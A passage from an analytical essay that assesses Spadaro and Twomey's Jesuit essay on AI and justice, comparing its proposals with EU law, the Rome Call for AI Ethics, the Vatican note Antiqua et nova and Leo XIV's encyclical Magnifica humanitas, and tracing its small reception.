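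The five OECD Principles that the essay summarises are inclusive growth and well-being; human-centred values and fairness; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. The five recommendations to governments are to invest in research, foster a digital ecosystem, create a policy environment that favours AI, prepare workers for a changing labour market, and cooperate internationally. The Italian version on the website of La Civiltà Cattolica gives human rights, the rule of law and democratic principles as the second principle and leaves out fairness, which is odd in an essay on justice. The G20's version of the principles is not binding.

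Spadaro and Twomey want more countries to adopt such principles and governments to find practical ways of applying them. They invite the Church to contribute "at local, national and international fora", but they don't say what it should ask for. Twomey's brief had proposed rules that a legislature could write down, but the essay uses none of them. The omission is strangest where the essay complains about "black boxes", because the brief had suggested a way around trade secrecy. Under "algorithmic verifiability", a company would keep its code secret but disclose enough for independent assessors to test what the system does.

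European law has since moved towards several of these proposals.

| Proposal in the 2018 brief | Nearest EU law | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Workers and applicants can demand an explanation when AI affects hiring, promotion or dismissal | Data protection law gives people information about the logic of automated decisions; the AI Act adds a right to an explanation for many high-risk uses | Rights depend on the kind of system and decision |
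| They can appeal to a human | Data protection law provides for human review of significant decisions | Covers decisions that a machine makes alone, so a token human signature can weaken it |
| Outsiders can verify an algorithm's effects without seeing the code | The AI Act requires technical records and a conformity check for high-risk systems | Makers of hiring software generally check themselves |
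| A human impact review is part of development | The AI Act requires some users of high-risk systems to assess the effect on fundamental rights | Most private employers are exempt |

The AI Act became law in 2024, and its main duties for high-risk systems, including software for hiring and dismissal, were due to apply in August 2026. An amendment then postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Some of these protections will therefore take effect more than nine years after Twomey's brief. Delivery riders and other platform workers have the protections closest to those he proposed, because a separate directive gives them explanations and human review. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national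 law.

Details of this kind determine whether a principle has any effect. If the Church asks governments only for "transparency", for instance, it might get a label on a chatbot rather than a full account of the chatbot's purpose. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment on 60 British policy issues in which a label had little effect on how far a chatbot persuaded people. A card that disclosed the chatbot's persuasive intent and exact instructions reduced persuasion on all 60 issues.

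### The second remedy: evangelising AI

Spadaro and Twomey put more hope in the people who build AI than in laws. They write that AI depends on the individuals who design systems, write code and handle data. These people's values determine how ethical the systems will be, and the code they write today will be the foundation of later systems. The group is small, probably hundreds of thousands of people. Spadaro and Twomey therefore call bringing them the Gospel and the Church's experience of ethics "the most likely way to change the culture and practice of AI". They offer no evidence for this claim and don't compare the mission with the laws they have just discussed.

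Spadaro and Twomey's model is the early Jesuits' practice of influencing the influential. They give no example, but the best known is Matteo Ricci, who entered China in 1583. He learned Chinese and won the respect of scholar-officials with mathematics, maps and clocks, hoping that a few eminent friends would open the country to Christianity. He made some notable converts, but the mission always depended on imperial favour, and in 1724 the emperor banned Christianity.

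Ricci sought out people with authority. His modern counterpart would presumably approach chief executives, investors and ministers, while data scientists are more like technicians who work for the powerful. If AI's owners are the arbiters of truth, the Jesuit method would be to approach them, and the essay is wrong to send its missionaries to data scientists instead.

The essay cites Thilo Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), an evaluation of ethical guidelines for AI, to support the view that character matters more than rules. Hagendorff thought such guidelines had little effect on what developers do. He cited an experiment by Andrew McNamara and colleagues (2018), in which reading a professional code of ethics made no significant difference to how students and working developers answered ethical dilemmas. Because a checklist can't foresee every situation, he wanted an ethics built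 on virtues, wider knowledge and responsible autonomy. This supports developing people's character over giving them written rules, but in the sentence the essay quotes, Hagendorff says checkboxes should not be the "only" tools. He also observed that economic incentives easily override ethical commitments, which is the main objection to relying on conscience.

An engineer who refuses to build something harmful can lose the job to someone who will build it. Posada similarly argues that codes of ethics lack any means of enforcement. The best reply is that companies depend on scarce experts, who can delay a project, insist on a test or tell the public what they know. Enforcing laws also requires such people, because inspectors can't watch every training run.

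Events in 2026 partly support both sides. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Public attention to the risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also left his company and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports in *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls. So people inside these companies do act on conscience, and the public listens when they speak, but neither company stopped building frontier models.

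On 8 October the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio went further in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). If people formed by the Church followed this advice, the companies would lose the staff on whom the essay's plan relies. Those people might do more good outside the companies, as regulators or witnesses, but that would differ from what the essay proposes.

Automation has also made the essay's picture of AI builders as people who write code out of date. Anthropic stated in a securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026). Sharing discernment with people who write code makes less sense when people write so little of it. Still, people direct and review the work, and they decide which goals and rules a model should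 follow. The experiment by Costello and colleagues suggests how large an effect one such decision can have. If anything, the premise that a few people's values matter a great deal is stronger than it was in 2020, though those people are now more likely to be setting policy for a model than writing its software.

The essay describes AI as a community "hungry for evangelization" but cites no one in that community who wants to be evangelized. Many programmers have another faith or none, and could reasonably resent being singled out for conversion because their jobs are important. Spadaro and Twomey could answer that people can pursue the common good and care for the poor without believing in God, and that a "culture of encounter" involves listening as well as preaching. That would mean offering the ethics to everyone and the Gospel to those who ask, a distinction the essay doesn't make.

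Twomey's remarks about gamers were an unpromising start to such an encounter. In a comment under McDermott's article, a reader who described herself as a Catholic computer scientist called the stereotype wrong and offensive. She also made a complaint that supports Twomey's case: "As a catholic in IT there is no guidance from the church."

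## The Rome Call, later Vatican teaching and the essay's reception

On 28 February 2020, six weeks after Spadaro and Twomey's essay appeared, a Vatican academy, Microsoft, IBM, a UN agency and the Italian government signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a short voluntary statement of principles. It offered some guidance to Catholics in computer science, which a computer scientist had complained in 2018 that the Church failed to provide. The essay and the Call have similar aims, but the documents don't show that either influenced the other.

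### Two texts from one discussion

The Vatican had been discussing AI for more than two years when the essay appeared. In November 2017 the Pontifical Council for Culture held an assembly on the future of humanity that covered thinking machines, genetics and neuroscience. In 2019 Francis asked the Pontifical Academy for Life, a body of experts mainly on bioethics, to study new technologies more systematically. The academy devoted its next two annual conferences to robots and then to AI, according to *Una ricerca etica condivisa nell'era digitale* ("Shared ethical research in the digital age", 2020), La Civiltà Cattolica's article presenting the Call. In September 2019 technology executives, academics and theologians met at the Vatican for a conference on the common good in the digital age. The Italian essay came out on 18 January 2020, the academy signed the Call on 28 February, and the English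 essay followed in March.

Neither version of the essay mentions the Call, although the English one appeared after the signing. An interdisciplinary group coordinated by the academy drafted the Call, according to Vatican News' *Pontifical Academy for Life* (2020). The Call has no footnotes to show what its drafters had read.

One document, the journal's article on the Rome Call, connects the Call to the essay. Its eighth footnote cites the essay and a European Commission report for a definition of AI, which is the least original part of the essay. The footnote proves that someone writing about the Call knew the essay soon after the signing, but not that the Call's drafters knew it.

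A simpler explanation for the resemblance is that anyone drawing on EU or OECD documents in early 2020 would have ended up with transparency, fairness, security and accountability. The article notes that the Call's principles agree with documents from several EU bodies, and Spadaro and Twomey summarise the OECD Principles and cite the EU's ethics guidelines. The essay and the Call are best described as parallel products of one Vatican discussion, although much of the essay's text came from Twomey's work for the G20.

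### What the signatories agreed to

The first signatories were Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia for the academy, Brad Smith for Microsoft, John Kelly III for IBM, Qu Dongyu for the UN's food agency (FAO) and Paola Pisano, Italy's minister for innovation. Vatican News also names the European Parliament as a signatory, but the journal's article describes the parliament's president, David Sassoli, only as present and interested. The academy was an unusual partner for software companies, since it was better known, as Fortune (2020) noted, for its part in the Church's positions on stem cell research, gene editing and cloning.

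The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) has parts on ethics, education and rights, and ends with six principles:

- Transparency: AI systems must in principle be explainable.
- Inclusion: everyone's needs count, so that everyone can benefit.
- Responsibility: people who design and deploy AI must act responsibly and openly.
- Impartiality: they must not create bias or act on it.
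- Reliability: systems must work reliably.
- Security and privacy: systems must be secure and respect users' privacy.

The Call's most useful idea, which comes before this list, is a suggested "duty of explanation" that would cover an algorithm's purpose as well as its criteria. Under such a duty, a lender would have to tell applicants whether its system predicts who will repay or who will earn it the most money. Spadaro and Twomey see that choice of purpose as a source of the AI owner's power, but they propose no remedy as specific as this duty.

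| | The essay | The Rome Call |
|---|---|---|
| The poor | Their exploitation for data is the central problem | Calls for rules to protect "the weak and the underprivileged", without using the word "poor" |
| Work | Expects AI to affect the jobs of billions | Wants technology to support people rather than gradually replace them; no discussion of unemployment |
| Corporate power | AI's owners and creators are "arbiters of truth" | Nothing on concentrated power |
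| Enforcement | Wants governments to put principles into practice; drafts no rules | Wants regulation of high-risk uses such as facial recognition; no penalty for signatories who break the principles |

Companies were unlikely to sign a text about the dangers of corporate power. Francis spoke more frankly in his speech to the academy the same day, which Paglia read because the pope was ill. The journal's article quotes his warning that a few people know everything about us while we know nothing about them, and that knowledge and wealth are accumulating in a few hands. The speech is much closer than the Call to the essay's position on corporate power.

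### Promises and moral credit

According to the article, the Call is neither a treaty nor an agreement, and nobody is responsible for making signatories comply. A signatory may not yet meet every principle, but it publicly accepts responsibility for working towards them, even if this requires some sacrifice.

The conditions on the Rome Call's *Join Us* page are a little stricter. An organisation must make concrete commitments, report on what it has done and have no policies incompatible with the principles. In return, it joins a network and appears on the Call's website. The page does not identify anyone who checks the reports or describe a procedure for removing a signatory.

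Critics of voluntary pledges call this kind of arrangement "ethics washing" because a company gains moral credit, and perhaps lighter regulation, for promises that outsiders can't enforce. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made the charge in April 2019 against the EU guidelines that the essay cites. He had sat on the group that wrote them, which by his count had four ethicists among its 52 members, and he complained that it had weakened its proposed red lines. The objection applies with more force to the Rome Call, which came later, because a company that signs it appears alongside an archbishop, and the Church's reputation is worth more to the company than that of an expert group.

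Defenders reply that signing commits companies to costs in how they develop and distribute their products, as the Rome Call website says. When the software company Salesforce signed, Archbishop Renzo Pegoraro, Paglia's successor, said that the point was to put ethics into practice (quoted in the Pontifical Academy for Life's *Salesforce signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics*, 2025). I think a better reply is that the Rome Call itself asks for regulation. A company that has signed a demand for new rules on facial recognition will look foolish if it later lobbies against them.

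Facial recognition also offers a rough test of the Call's influence. In June 2020 IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until a national law governed it. Both had signed the Call less than four months before. But Amazon, which hadn't signed, suspended police use of its own system the same week. All three were responding to the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, so the Call was probably not the reason. It may have made the decision easier inside IBM and Microsoft, though that is hard to show.

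The list of signatories has grown mainly through religions and universities. Francis set up the RenAIssance Foundation in 2021 to promote the Call, according to Vatican News (2024), which also reported the Archbishop of Canterbury's endorsement. Eight universities, including Johannesburg and Florida, signed at a summit described in the University of Notre Dame's *Looking Back at the Rome Call for AI Ethics*. In his 2023 *Address to Participants in the "Rome Call" Meeting*, Francis welcomed a rabbi and a Muslim sheikh alongside the companies. Eleven world religions took part in a signing event in Hiroshima in July 2024, after which the Vatican (2024) described the Call as representative of most people on the planet. That description is generous, since a religious leader's signature doesn't show what believers think about algorithms or whether they have heard of the Call.

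The Call was still active in 2026, but its growth had shifted away from companies. The chipmaker Qualcomm, which signed in June 2025, and Salesforce, which signed in October 2025, are the latest corporate signatories in the news list on the Rome Call website. The news from 2026 is mostly about conferences and agreements between institutions, including one that the academy signed with the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace on 16 November.

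### *Antiqua et nova*

In January 2025 two Vatican departments, the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and the Dicastery for Culture and Education, issued *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a joint note on artificial and human intelligence. Spadaro had been under-secretary of the Dicastery for Culture and Education since January 2024, a rank below the prefect and the secretaries. The heads and secretaries of both departments signed the note, but Spadaro did not. It names no individual drafters, so his job is not evidence that he wrote any of it.

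The note raises the same concerns as the essay but is clearer about whom they involve. Paragraph 53 objects to the concentration of power over AI "in the hands of a few powerful companies", and paragraph 64 warns that these companies may keep the value AI creates while the businesses that use it get little. Paragraph 41 lists developers, owners, users and regulators separately, whereas Spadaro and Twomey shift between creators, owners and programmers. Paragraph 52 warns of new forms of poverty and a wider digital divide, drawing on Francis's view that digital technology has already increased inequality.

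The note says more than the essay about how AI can harm people who keep their jobs. Spadaro and Twomey expect AI to make workers more productive, and say that all workers will have to adapt as machines become more capable. Paragraph 67 of the note warns that AI can also deskill workers, put them under automated surveillance and force them to keep pace with machines. Twomey's 2018 brief included workplace rules that dealt with some of these problems, but the essay left those rules out. Paragraphs 68 to 70 of the note cover job losses and conclude that AI should assist human judgement rather than replace it.

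Spadaro and Twomey define AI by what it can do, whereas paragraphs 10 to 12 of the note criticise treating intelligence as a set of functions. The note holds that human intelligence involves the whole person, including the body, emotions and moral sense, and that a machine that produces the right answers still doesn't think. A reader can reject this view and accept everything the note says about surveillance at work, but the view explains why the note discusses Aristotle and Aquinas at such length before it turns to companies.

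The notes to its chapters on AI and on human intelligence cite neither the essay nor the Rome Call. The chapter on ethics cites Francis's speech of 28 February 2020, the day the Call was signed.

### *Magnifica humanitas*

Pope Leo XIV signed *Magnifica humanitas*, his encyclical on AI, on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after *Rerum Novarum*. He presents AI as one of the "new things" of the present (paragraphs 3 and 4), which is close to the essay's closing appeal to *Rerum Novarum*.

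That match is weak evidence of influence. Leo took his name partly in honour of that encyclical's author, Leo XIII. Dunch (2025) reported in *Pope Leo XIV can bring Catholic social teaching into the A.I. age* that, two days after his election, Leo told the cardinals that AI posed new challenges for "human dignity, justice and labor". A Catholic looking for a precedent for a new industrial revolution would hardly need the essay to find Leo XIII's encyclical. In paragraph 97 of his own encyclical, Leo refers readers to earlier Church work on AI. His footnote there lists *Antiqua et nova*, several papal messages and a theological commission's study, but not the essay or the Rome Call. Leo does cite *The Lord of the Rings* elsewhere, but encyclicals mostly cite popes and councils, so the omission proves little.

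Leo goes well beyond the essay in his treatment of power. He writes that private companies, often with more resources than governments, now drive technology (paragraph 5) and set the terms on which others can take part in digital life (paragraph 95). He then uses the principles that Spadaro and Twomey left unnamed. He says that because many people contribute to data, its ownership should not be left solely in private hands, and societies should look for ways to manage it as a shared good (paragraph 108). He invokes subsidiarity to argue that communities should be able to make choices about AI, instead of merely overseeing standards that others have set (paragraph 109).

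Paragraph 107 contains an objection to the essay's main remedy, though Leo doesn't mention the essay. He writes that a more moral AI is "not enough if that morality is determined by a ...". Spadaro and Twomey wanted to improve AI by bringing the Gospel to a few hundred thousand experts. Even if they had fully succeeded, a small group with better values would still be deciding for everybody. Leo demands strong laws and independent oversight in paragraph 106, and in paragraph 111 he also makes a special appeal to developers for transparency and responsibility towards the communities they affect.

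Leo writes in paragraph 153 that rich societies automate quickly and risk unemployment, while poorer regions stay stuck with underpaid labour and partial technology. Spadaro and Twomey lost this distinction when they cut McKinsey's point about wages. Leo asks that every introduction of AI come with verifiable measures to protect jobs, retrain workers and give them a say (paragraph 156). He doesn't say who would verify these measures, but a union could at least put the demand to an employer.

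His largest addition concerns the poor. He names the preferential option for the poor (paragraph 78) and describes groups harmed by opaque algorithms (paragraph 80), much as Spadaro and Twomey do. In paragraph 173 he discusses the people who make AI possible: those who label data and filter disturbing material for very low pay, and children who work in dangerous conditions to supply minerals for devices. The essay treats the poor as people whose data a company takes or whom a system misjudges. It would overlook a woman paid a few dollars a day to label violent videos if she had no data worth taking and never applied for a loan.

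Leo also writes that injustice comes from structures as well as from individuals' wrong choices (paragraph 79). This view fits a case like Robodebt better than the essay's emphasis on programmers' flaws does.

### A small reception

Little of this later teaching can be traced to the essay. The essay's traceable reception is also small and consists mostly of copies. Creatori di futuro, an Italian website, reproduces the Italian text, and God Gossip reproduces the English. The essay also appears in the journal's own anthology, but this is weak evidence of outside interest because Spadaro, the journal's editor at the time, wrote the volume's introduction, according to La Civiltà Cattolica. A 2021 Italian bibliography on social morality lists the essay without discussing it. Citations are also harder to find because the essay has different headlines in print and online.

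The Rome Call is an easier starting point for scholars than the essay because it has a date, famous signatories and a website. Santoro's (2025) law-journal article *Chiesa cattolica e intelligenza artificiale* traces the Church's action on AI from the Call to the Vatican's own guidelines.

The nearest thing to a reply is the article that cited the essay for its definition of AI, published in the same journal within months. Its author argues that relying on the moral sense of those who research and design algorithms isn't enough, and wants intermediate social bodies to represent users at every stage. He or she gives Engineers Without Borders as an example, because the group wants engineering degrees to teach the social and political effects of technology. This proposal is a direct alternative to the essay's "sharing discernment with data scientists", but the author doesn't present it as a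 criticism of Spadaro and Twomey.
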